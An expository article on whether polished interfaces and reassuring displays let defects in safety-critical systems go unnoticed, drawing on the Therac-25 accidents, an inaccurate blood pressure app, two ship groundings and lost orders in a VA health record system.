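# Polished interfaces and hidden defects in safety-critical software and automated systems

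## What polish and reliability are, and how one could hide the other

Safety-critical software is software whose mistakes can injure people or cause other serious losses. It runs radiation machines and aircraft, manages hospital records, and advises people who must decide quickly. Its users mostly see a screen, which can be attractive and easy to use even when the program, the data or the advice behind it is wrong. Designers, psychologists and accident investigators have therefore asked whether a good-looking screen makes users check less, so that mistakes go unnoticed and do harm.

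Instant Blood Pressure, a phone app sold in Apple's iTunes store from June 2014 to July 2015, is an example of a product that looked finished but gave wrong results. The user laid a finger over the camera, held the phone to the chest and got a reading. Plante, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) report in *User experience of instant blood pressure* that when they compared the app with a research-grade monitor, the app showed 78% of the monitor's high readings (140/90 or above) as not high. Yet people had downloaded it more than 148,000 times, and its latest version averaged 4.0 stars out of five. Of 81 people who tried it at clinics, 75% enjoyed using it and 52% thought it accurate. According to KQED's *Researchers Find Blood Pressure App Highly Inaccurate CEO Cries Scientific Misconduct*, the manufacturer disputed the accuracy figures and called the method faulty, while the lead researcher defended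 the findings.

The clinic study did not vary how the app looked, so it cannot show whether good looks helped sell a bad product. Plante and colleagues suspected that people liked the app because of its readings. People whose reading was well above their own guess enjoyed the app less than people whose reading matched it, which suggests that falsely reassuring results may have pleased buyers. Whether their readings were higher than, similar to or lower than expected, people thought the app was about equally accurate.

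### The terms

*Polish* is how attractive, smooth, fluent, realistic or finished an interface or output looks. In 1998, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined *usability* as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular setting (wording reproduced by the website Userfocus). ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a later edition, treats usability as an outcome of use, so it cannot be judged from a screenshot. A form in soft colours with a hidden save button is polished but hard to use. A clerk with ten years' practice may find a grey text terminal very usable.

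*Perceived usability* is how easy people think a system is to use. A nurse may find a dosing screen easy and still enter the wrong dose on it. Studies disagree about how closely such judgments match performance. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) describes a pooled analysis of published studies that found generally weak correlations among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and a replication on industrial usability studies that found strong ones. If the industrial result holds more generally, users' satisfaction is a useful indicator of how well they perform. It is still a poor indicator of whether the software is correct, because a person can finish a task quickly and be satisfied even when the software gives a wrong answer.

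*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what it is required to do, over a stated period and in stated conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm. An infusion pump that stops with a loud alarm several times a day is unreliable, but it may hurt nobody if a nurse and a spare pump are nearby. Another pump might perfectly follow a specification that permits a lethal dose. It would pass *verification*, the check that a system meets its specification, but should fail *validation*, the check that it serves its intended use safely. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), a study of a radiation therapy machine whose software errors played a part in patients' deaths, concludes that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, not of the software alone.

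A *defect* is a flaw in software, data or design that can produce a wrong result, called a *failure*. Defects can go unnoticed for years. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call the flaw a fault and explain that it stays dormant until some input or condition activates it and puts part of the system into a wrong state. A failure follows only if the wrong state reaches the output, which often does not happen. They write that most of the design and programming faults left in large, complex software need rare and intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests to activate them. A demonstration or a month of pleasant use can therefore easily pass without activating one.

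A *silent failure* is one that the interface does not show, so the system appears to work normally. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure, and reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.) The blood pressure app seems to have failed both visibly and silently. Plante and colleagues excluded 17 of their 101 volunteers from the analysis because the app's values were missing, and a missing value is hard to overlook. A falsely normal reading, however, looked like any other reading.

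The remaining terms describe the user, and they matter most for a *decision aid*, a system that gives someone information, warnings or advice but leaves the decision to them. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output, and *overreliance* is acting on it when it is wrong. In their research review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. A pilot may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to engage it, and a clerk may distrust an accounting system but rely on its figures every day because the office has no other.

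*Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the system's reliability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Good calibration does not prevent every accident, because someone who rightly places great trust in a highly reliable system can still act on a rare wrong answer.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or miss what it omits, instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. One of their examples is the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches. Users accepted the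 system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. The software's appearance plays no part in that account, so automation bias can do great damage even without a polished interface.

### The claim in three steps

"Polish hides defects" sounds like one claim. It contains three, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Polish raises judged quality.
2. Higher judged quality lowers checking.
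3. Less checking lets defects cause harm.

Researchers can test how appearance affects judged quality by changing a product's look and asking people to rate it. Psychologists use the term "aesthetic-usability effect" for the tendency to judge attractive things easier to use. But a rating is an opinion, and someone who gives a program top marks may still check every figure it produces.

Evidence about checking has to come from what people did, such as what they opened, compared, questioned or corrected. Lee and See cite research suggesting that operators monitor highly trusted automation less often. That kind of trust grows largely from watching the automation work, however, and trust that comes from an attractive screen might affect monitoring differently. In the experiments they review, people whose only task was to watch the automation detected almost all its failures, while people who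 had several other tasks and a highly reliable system detected fewer. Contrary to what one might expect, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Checking less is not always a mistake, since a person with limited time has good reason to look less often at something that seldom goes wrong.

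Less checking causes harm only if there is a defect to find, the check could have exposed it, and no other barrier, such as a mechanical limit on the dose, stops the error. For example, a user who distrusted the blood pressure app but had no arm cuff would have had nothing to compare the reading with.

### Three routes to a missed error

An interface can let errors past its users by several routes, and only one of them is about looks.

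An attractive surface can raise trust. Lee and See report that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In one study they cite, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy and an informal one made it seem less so, though neither had any bearing on the article's accuracy. Surface features that raise trust could therefore lead readers to check less.

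Making a procedure smoother can remove a check. Typing a value twice is tedious, but it gives the operator a second chance to notice that the first entry was wrong. Leveson and Turner point to Therac-25 features that spared operators from re-entering prescriptions after a mistake and later let them confirm with a carriage return, changes that "enhanced usability at the expense of safety". This can happen without any change in the operator's trust or the screen's appearance.

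A display can misstate or omit the system's internal state. For example, a panel light might come on when the computer sends the command to close a valve, whether or not the valve moves. Even a skeptical operator who checks the light every minute will then believe that the valve is shut. To find out whether it is, the operator needs another source, such as a flow meter.

Much writing on the subject uses words like "slick" and "user-friendly" without distinguishing these routes. Even careful work can group them. Kahn and colleagues, for example, treat a system's overall design, the structure of its interface and the way it gives feedback as a single technical factor in automation bias. That is reasonable for a broad framework, but the routes need different remedies. A plainer panel would not correct the valve light, and correcting the light would not restore a missing confirmation step. To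 isolate the effect of appearance, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the procedure and the information the same.

### Counting the errors that get through

A short formula shows what is at stake:

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The *error rate* is the share of cases in which the system's output is wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of those errors that users notice and correct before they cause harm. The example below uses invented numbers for two hypothetical decision aids, one plain and one polished.

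| Per 100 cases | Plain system | Polished system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 4 | 3 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Errors that users catch | 2 | 0.6 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 2.4 |

The polished system is more accurate than the plain one but lets more errors through. The two let through the same number when 3 × (1 − c) = 2, where c is the share of the polished system's errors that its users catch. This gives c = 1/3, so the polished system does better if its users catch more than a third of its errors. If it were wrong in only 2 cases out of 100, it would match the plain system even if its users caught nothing, and with fewer errors than that it would do better however few they caught.

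In practice the two rates are not independent. Lee and See's review suggests that people with other work to do detect fewer failures when automation is highly reliable, so part of the fall from 50% to 20% could come from better accuracy rather than polish. An experiment on polish therefore has to hold the error rate fixed. The formula also counts a misspelt address and a tenfold overdose as one error each, and it leaves out cases where users change a right answer to a wrong one.

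It also gives a rate per case, and popular products handle more cases. Plante and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 90% of consumers would be willing to download an app with at least four stars, compared with 15% for a two-star app. An inaccurate app that people like can therefore do more total harm than an equally inaccurate one they dislike, even if both groups of users check equally well.

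### The case for good interfaces

Poor interfaces also cause harm. Tired people skip a check that takes six clicks on a cluttered screen, and a warning doesn't help if nobody notices it. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, after the US road-safety regulator had examined nearly a thousand crashes involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software. The company acknowledged that the controls on Autosteer, the steering feature, might not be prominent or broad enough to prevent misuse. The remedy included more prominent visual alerts. When Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was unclear whether the remedy had worked, and the regulator had opened a new investigation.

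People can also trust automation too little. Lee and See note that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Displays can help people judge when to rely on a system. In one task that Lee and See describe, experimenters used brightness to mark how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. Lee and See recommend that designers aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, for instance by showing the automation's past performance and its intermediate results. Such a display could raise the catch rate in the formula, and it could also be polished. Polish might even be a fair clue to quality where a maker takes the same care over testing as over appearance, though how often makers do this probably varies a good deal between industries.

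### Kinds of evidence

Accident investigations can reconstruct how a particular crew missed a particular error, but they provide little evidence of how often such errors occur. They also make it easy to settle on one cause. Leveson and Turner complain that most earlier accounts of the accidents they studied blamed a software error alone, when organisational, managerial and technical factors usually combine to cause accidents.

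Laboratory experiments can change an interface's polish and nothing else, which makes them the best evidence on cause, though the tasks tend to be short and the participants have little to lose. Usage statistics record how often people accept, override or miss a system's output in real work. But a well-liked system may also differ from a disliked one in reliability, training and workload, and the statistics seldom separate the effects of these differences.

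Trials of AI decision aids can show working professionals errors planted on purpose, called *seeded errors*, and count how many they catch. These trials measure overreliance on wrong advice, but they can't show whether fluent prose caused it unless they vary the wording separately from the content. Legal records can document what a product did after it passed its demonstrations and certification tests, and sometimes what its makers knew, but they cover only disputes that reached a court or regulator.

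## The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses. Its operator's screen has often been blamed since, so the case is useful for working out how far a screen can explain such accidents.

Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. There was never an official accident investigation, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*, and the record is incomplete. For example, one person wrote the software over several years, but employees of the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), who testified in one lawsuit knew nothing about his education or experience.

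A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are later estimates, and nobody can determine the exact figures.

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Patient died of her cancer; the overdose had ruined her hip |
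| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Minor disability and scarring |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Patient died of the overdose after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Patient died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Patient, already terminally ill, died of complications in April |

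### What the software took over

The machine accelerated electrons into a beam. For shallow tumours it treated the patient with the electrons, and for deeper ones it fired them at a target to produce X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed many of them.

A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam until it was weak enough to be safe. The X-ray position held the target and the filter. In the third, "field light" position, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam was supposed to be off. The main danger was that a strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

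An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with hardware. It had independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented the machine from running in an unsafe state. Its computer only added convenience to equipment that could work without one. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25. The new software both positioned the turntable and checked its position, so a software error could make the positioning and the check fail together.

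AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 but left out programming errors, arguing that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number.

### The editing fault at Tyler

By March 1986, the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years. On 21 March, a man came in for his ninth session. The operator typed his prescription quickly, then noticed that she had entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she pressed B to turn on the beam.

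Several parts of the program ran at once and shared data without properly waiting for one another. A quick correction could therefore reach one part of the machine and miss another:

1. When the operator first reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the program recorded that data entry was complete. It had already looked up the beam settings for the mode she had typed, X-ray.
2. The program began setting a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
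3. It was meant to watch for corrections during that time. But a programming mistake switched off the watch after the first of several short delays, so it missed any correction that she made and finished in the remaining seconds.
4. The part of the program that moved the turntable did read the correction, and put the turntable in the position for electrons.
5. The beam settings were still those for X-rays, and apparently nothing in the software compared the two.

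The patient received a concentrated electron beam at high current, on an area about a centimetre across, in less than a second.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. A sheet on the side of the machine explained the number only as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been too high or too low. The display showed that 6 units had been delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured radiation.

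The operator pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine fired again while the patient was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken.

Pressing P was reasonable, given what the operator knew. The machine stopped often, usually for harmless reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes, and *Medical Devices* adds that the company had expected to use the messages only during development. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

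The Therac-25 stopped and displayed an error, so the failure was not quite silent. But the display showed a small dose after an enormous one, and an operator who believed the patient had received too little radiation would naturally give the rest.

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical problem, but an outside engineering firm found none. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. The intercom now worked, so she heard him moaning and rushed in.

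The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error message. It depended on how fast she edited, and Hager needed practice before he could type quickly enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that editing speed mattered. Slow, careful testing was therefore likely to miss a fault that a skilled operator could trigger in ordinary work.

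### The counter at Yakima

The accident at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital on 17 January 1987 came from a different fault. While preparing for treatment, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. Whenever the counter was zero, the program skipped its check that the turntable was in the right position, because zero was supposed to mean that everything was in order.

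The counter was one byte long, so it could count only to 255 before returning to zero. As a result, on every 256th pass the program treated the turntable as correctly placed without checking its position.

The operator had moved the turntable to the field light position to line up the patient. Just as the counter reached zero, he gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back. The console showed "beam ready" and he pressed B. The machine fired at full energy with the mirror in the beam's path instead of the X-ray target.

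This time the display showed no dose or dose rate, probably because the field light position has no chamber to measure the dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused with a message that may have disappeared too quickly for the operator to read. He pressed P. The machine paused again and showed only the word "flatness". He heard the patient say something over the intercom but couldn't make it out, and went in. The console still showed only 7 rads, the total from two small film exposures made earlier to check the patient's position.

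AECL measured 4,000 to 5,000 rads for one such firing, so pressing P roughly doubled the overdose. AECL's fix was to have the program set the variable to a fixed nonzero value on every pass instead of incrementing it.

The same fault may have caused the Hamilton accident eighteen months earlier. The console there also showed "no dose" and a pause, and the operator tried five times in all before the machine locked her out. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official thought it was probably the same problem, though Leveson and Turner treat this as speculation. AECL had blamed a faulty switch but could not reproduce that failure either.

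### The checks that convenience removed

The two typing-saving features that Leveson and Turner criticise each took away a check.

The original design required operators to enter some information twice. They set the field size and machine angle by hand beside the patient, then typed the values at a console in another room. The computer compared the two sets and refused to continue if they differed. Operators complained that this took too long, so before installing the first machine, AECL let them copy the values by pressing the return key. Because a copied value always matched the original, the comparison could no longer catch a mistake made at the patient's side. Only the operator could catch it, by checking the screen, and *Medical Devices* calls it unrealistic to assume that operators would do this carefully before pressing return.

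The other feature let operators correct one item without re-entering the whole prescription. Full re-entry would have let them check every value again. It would also have required a reset, which sent the program back to an earlier phase and would presumably have made it look up the beam settings again. AECL relied on this procedure after the Tyler accidents, when it sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key, tape over the contacts, and reset and retype the whole prescription after any mistake. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the hazard, and that it implied the inconvenience to operators mattered more than the need to disable the key.

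Leveson and Turner also describe the P key as convenient. A more serious error forced a complete reset, but after a "pause" the operator could restart the beam by pressing P, up to five times in a row. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three, and it and the regulator had not settled the matter when the Tyler accidents happened.

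At Tyler, the prescription on the screen was correct by the time the operator turned on the beam, so checking it again would have found nothing. The shortcuts did damage there mainly by letting her work quickly. Full re-entry would probably have prevented both Tyler overdoses, but only because of how the program worked. Typing played no part in the 1987 Yakima accident. The clearest harm from convenience is the extra radiation that patients received when operators pressed P.

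### Was the interface to blame?

The engineering website Create Digital writes that the operator's interface "also played a part" in the accidents. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of the machine, which killed two patients, goes further. It lists a poor user interface and an obscure error message among the causes, along with software bugs and the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently. Leveson and Turner, however, call the interface "really a side issue".

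Their best evidence comes from the older Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same software fault. He had noticed that its fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. The students were making mistakes and correcting them in unusual ways. Borger's experiments showed that particular editing sequences were associated with the blown fuses, and that the fault was the same one as at Tyler. On the Therac-20, though, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

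This comparison is strong evidence that the missing interlocks turned a nuisance into a fatal accident, although the two machines also differed in other ways, so it is not a controlled experiment. The second Tyler accident also supports this conclusion. The operator said that the beam fired once and she then went straight to her patient, but he still died. Even a clear error message would have come too late to save him. The 1987 Yakima accident came from a different fault, but an AECL manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler, which AECL had not yet installed, would have prevented it.

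The interface was more than a side issue in one respect. A message that plainly warned of a possible overdose might have stopped the operators at Hamilton, Tyler and Yakima from firing the beam again. It might also have protected later patients. After the March accident at Tyler, staff didn't understand the error message and kept treating people with the machine for the rest of the day. The interface made the accidents worse and harder to diagnose, but a better one alone would not have made the machine safe.

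The Therac-20 is also an example of how old software can inspire false confidence. AECL built the Therac-25 program on code from an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electrons. Its quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowing until the shared fault was discovered. Anyone who did know might have taken the Therac-20's record as proof that the code was sound, when the interlocks had been preventing its errors from causing harm. According to Leveson, even the Therac-25 software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and she thinks AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

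### Reassurance without good looks

The Therac-25 case is evidence for two of the ways an interface can let errors past its users. First, smoother procedures removed points where a person or the machine might have stopped. Second, the displays did not show the machine's true state. "Verified" meant that the values set by hand matched those at the console, and it did not cover the beam's internal settings. The dose readings were worse, because they were low or absent during an overdose. An operator who distrusted the machine would have had little evidence besides the patient's reaction.

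Nothing in the case suggests that an attractive interface made anyone less cautious. Operators worked at a text terminal with numbered error codes. Tim Still, the physicist at the Marietta hospital, complained that the software left rubbish and wrong information on the screen. The word "verified" would have been just as misleading on an ugly screen, though its tidiness could be called a kind of polish.

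Staff trusted the machine too much because their training had stressed its safety mechanisms, its past stoppages had been harmless, and AECL had assured them it was safe. After the Hamilton accident, AECL modified the turntable switches and claimed that this made the system at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima physicist later cited that figure to explain why the hospital had not believed that its first patient received an overdose. AECL had also told the hospital that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

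### Friendly interfaces since then

Looking back after three decades in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) finds that the conflict between safe and friendly interfaces persists. When she reviewed several newer safety-critical systems, she was surprised by how many had unsafe features. Some let operators turn off alarms without showing that they were off, so someone starting a shift could assume that silence meant nothing was wrong. Her rule is that it should be easy to put a system into a safe state and hard to put it into a dangerous one. The Therac-25's P key broke that rule because pressing it once could restart the beam after a dose error.

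She also argues that it's unrealistic to rely on operators to catch errors when the design gives them no way to do so. In some later radiation accidents, operators could not see error messages or react to them, and investigators blamed the operators anyway. But she warns that coding mistakes like those in the Therac-25 are unusual, and that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. In those cases the program does what was specified, but the specification is wrong. Engineers who learned from this case only to write cleaner code would miss the cause of most software accidents.

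AECL's final repair plan, from July 1987, changed both the hardware and the screen. It added an independent circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a sensor that showed operators the turntable's actual position. It also replaced the numbered codes with plain messages. After any interruption involving the dose, operators had to re-enter every value before restarting, which brought back some of the tedium AECL had earlier removed. Leveson reports no known Therac-25 accidents after these changes, but AECL made so many at once that it is impossible to tell how much the better screen contributed.

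## Investigations of ship navigation displays and hospital records

The Therac-25's operators saw an error message, but in the four cases below, people relied on a display or record that looked normal. Two ships ran aground while their navigation displays showed them in safe water. A hospital system accepted thousands of orders that never arrived, and a database with deleted entries became evidence against nurses.

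### The Royal Majesty's position display

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 nautical miles from there. Nobody died or was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the trouble to a loose cable.

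The ship took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver lost the satellites because its antenna cable had separated. It then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the last known one using only the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not correct for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest for more than 34 hours.

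The officers at the central console saw a map with the planned route, the buoys along it and their own ship's position. When the receiver changed mode, they could see no change in the map. The captain often visited the bridge to check on progress, and on one visit that evening the displays showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned route.

The receiver gave only a weak warning. It chirped like a wristwatch for one second in total and then displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. It was in the chart room behind the console, so an officer at the console could not easily see or hear it. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not noticed them. The receiver also had a switch for a loud external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

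Two automatic checks should have caught the error. Raytheon had programmed its receiver to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning. But STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blank fields or stop sending data, so the autopilot did not check for the mark.

The autopilot also did its own dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. When the receiver had satellite signals, its position included the drift caused by wind and current, which dead reckoning left out. After the cable failed, both devices were dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, so the difference stayed near zero however far the ship drifted, and the alarm did not sound.

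The crew's manual checks had a similar weakness. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the screen. Loran-C, another radio navigation system, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them, since regular comparison should have exposed the error. A depth alarm might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero metres.

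The officers also had cues from outside the ship. At about 19:00, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, 17 miles to the west, and glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy, but he told the master that he had because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

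At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered and heeled over. The master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The master had the two navigation systems compared only after the grounding, and then learned that the GPS position was wrong.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as a combination of the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's poor training, flaws in the bridge system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It called the equipment fault a "silent" failure. That term describes the console better than the receiver, which showed the small "SOL" and "DR" messages for nearly all of the voyage.

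According to the NTSB, the officers missed so much partly because the "convincing" map gave a prominent and seemingly accurate picture of the ship's course. The system had also worked well for three and a half years, and the officers had seen "SOL" and "DR" so often during brief signal problems that they may have learned to ignore them.

During those brief problems, which the crew called "chopping", the map jumped about, the loud position alarm usually sounded, and the officers noticed and switched the autopilot to another mode. They caught the bad data even though the map was as polished then as on the night of the accident. This suggests that the lack of an obvious disturbance mattered more than the map's general appearance, though its smooth movement also helped reassure them.

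### The Nova Cura's electronic chart

On 20 April 2016, the Dutch freighter Nova Cura struck a reef in the strait between the Greek island of Lesbos and Turkey and became a total loss. Its electronic chart gave the depth there as 112 metres, and the ship needed less than six. The captain could see rocks through the clear water, but the screen still showed the reef about 400 metres to the north.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Digital navigation* (2017) traces the error to old data. Surveyors had last charted the area in 1967, with analogue equipment, and the Greek charts based on that survey put the reef in the wrong place. The Greek navy's hydrographic service had only four vessels and gave priority to major ports, so it made its first electronic chart of the strait, in 2004, by converting the existing paper one.

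Electronic charts carry a code for the quality of the data beneath them, called the Category of Zone of Confidence (CATZOC). The hydrographic service that makes a chart assigns a category to each area:

| Category | Accuracy of positions | Accuracy of a 30-metre depth | Search of the seafloor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | ±5 m | ±0.8 m | Full, with all significant features detected |
| A2 | ±20 m | ±1.6 m | Full, with all significant features detected |
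| B | ±50 m | ±1.6 m | Incomplete; uncharted hazards unlikely but possible |
| C | ±500 m | ±3.5 m | Incomplete; irregular depths may be expected |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Incomplete; large irregularities may be expected |
| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The area around the reef was in category U, so nobody had determined how reliable its data were. Even category C allowed an error of 400 metres, so a careful navigator who saw a U would have had good reason to stay much farther from the reef.

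The first mate thought a turning point on the route was too close to the shallow water, so he and the captain moved it from 415 metres away to between 500 and 600. That would have been sensible on a good chart, but neither the captain nor the second mate, who had planned the original voyage, knew about the category. The navigation system hid the layer showing it by default, and leaving the layer on cluttered the screen. The year of the survey was in a separate report that, on some systems, took several menus to reach. A paper chart always shows a small diagram of its sources.

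The screen could also create *false precision*, showing positions more exactly than the data justified. Some electronic charts are scans of paper ones, and their pixels become visible when the user zooms in too far. The Nova Cura's chart instead stored each coastline and depth as separate data and redrew them at every scale. Its lines stayed sharp at any magnification, even though zooming in added no information about where the reef was. The system also used accurate GPS to draw the ship's position on the chart. But the displayed distance between ship and reef could be no more accurate than the worse of the two positions, and the reef's was wrong by 400 metres.

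Checks on the chart before its release did not catch the defect. A regional centre checks mainly whether electronic charts follow the agreed standard and fit together, rather than whether a reef is in the right place. The chart trade calls this validation, though it is closer to verification, which is a check against a specification.

The crew had other chances to notice. On the screen, the shallow area ended abruptly at the border between the Greek and Turkish charts. A real reef would not end this way, but the crew did not find it unusual. Two lighthouses on Lesbos used coloured beams to mark the danger, and the ship grounded where the red and green beams overlapped. The captain had seen the lights but thought one of them marked a different shallow. A British paper chart, which included information from satellite images, showed shallow water where the ship grounded. Its publisher had also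 produced a digital overlay of the differences in 2013, but the Nova Cura did not have it.

The Dutch Safety Board put much of the responsibility on the crew's preparation. The captain had changed the route during the voyage to save two hours and load a container that day, and nobody redid the planning. The Board concluded that with adequate preparation the ship would not have gone there.

The Dutch Safety Board also warned that the system's modernity "obscures the fact" that a chart may rest on very unreliable data, and that zooming in can give a crew a false sense of accuracy. It asked the International Hydrographic Organization, which sets chart standards, to impose conditions on the age and reliability of the data.

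The argument is plausible, but the accident is weak evidence for it. The Board mostly writes that modern screens "may" or "could" mislead users. Its firmest finding about the crew is that they did not know about the quality category, and someone who doesn't know about it won't look it up, however the screen looks. The Greek paper chart also showed 112 metres at the same spot, so digital presentation did not create the error, although it did move the warning about old data out of sight.

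### The "unknown queue" in a hospital record system

In October 2020, a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, became the first US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital to use a new electronic health record from Cerner, now part of Oracle. Clinicians used it to order scans, tests and follow-up appointments. They chose a destination from a drop-down list and signed the order, and the system accepted it as successful.

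According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), the list of destinations for orders included some that did not match the service the clinician wanted. If a clinician chose one of these, the system put the order in a holding area called the "unknown queue" without giving an alert, and the intended department never received it. A VA leader compared this to a post office that stuffs undeliverable letters behind a bush instead of returning them to the sender.

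VA's old record system displayed an error message when a clinician entered an invalid order and would not let them sign it. The new system removed that check and falsely confirmed such orders instead. A clinician could in theory have telephoned every department to ask whether each order had arrived, but computerised ordering is supposed to make such calls unnecessary.

Patients exposed the problem within four days by asking about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported a lost order, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000. Between October 2020 and June 2021, the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, including 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

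VA's health administration began a clinical review in June 2021. Its reviewers made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 harmful events:

- 2 were major. In one, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but the order went to the queue. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to use a razor, and was admitted to a psychiatric ward.
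- 52 were moderate. One patient never received compression stockings and later needed urgent care for worsening swelling.
- 95 were minor, a category that VA defines as involving no injury and no extra care. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment.

The figure of 149 refers to events, not patients. Some patients had several orders in the queue, and one had 29. The VA Office of Inspector General did not independently verify the health administration's data.

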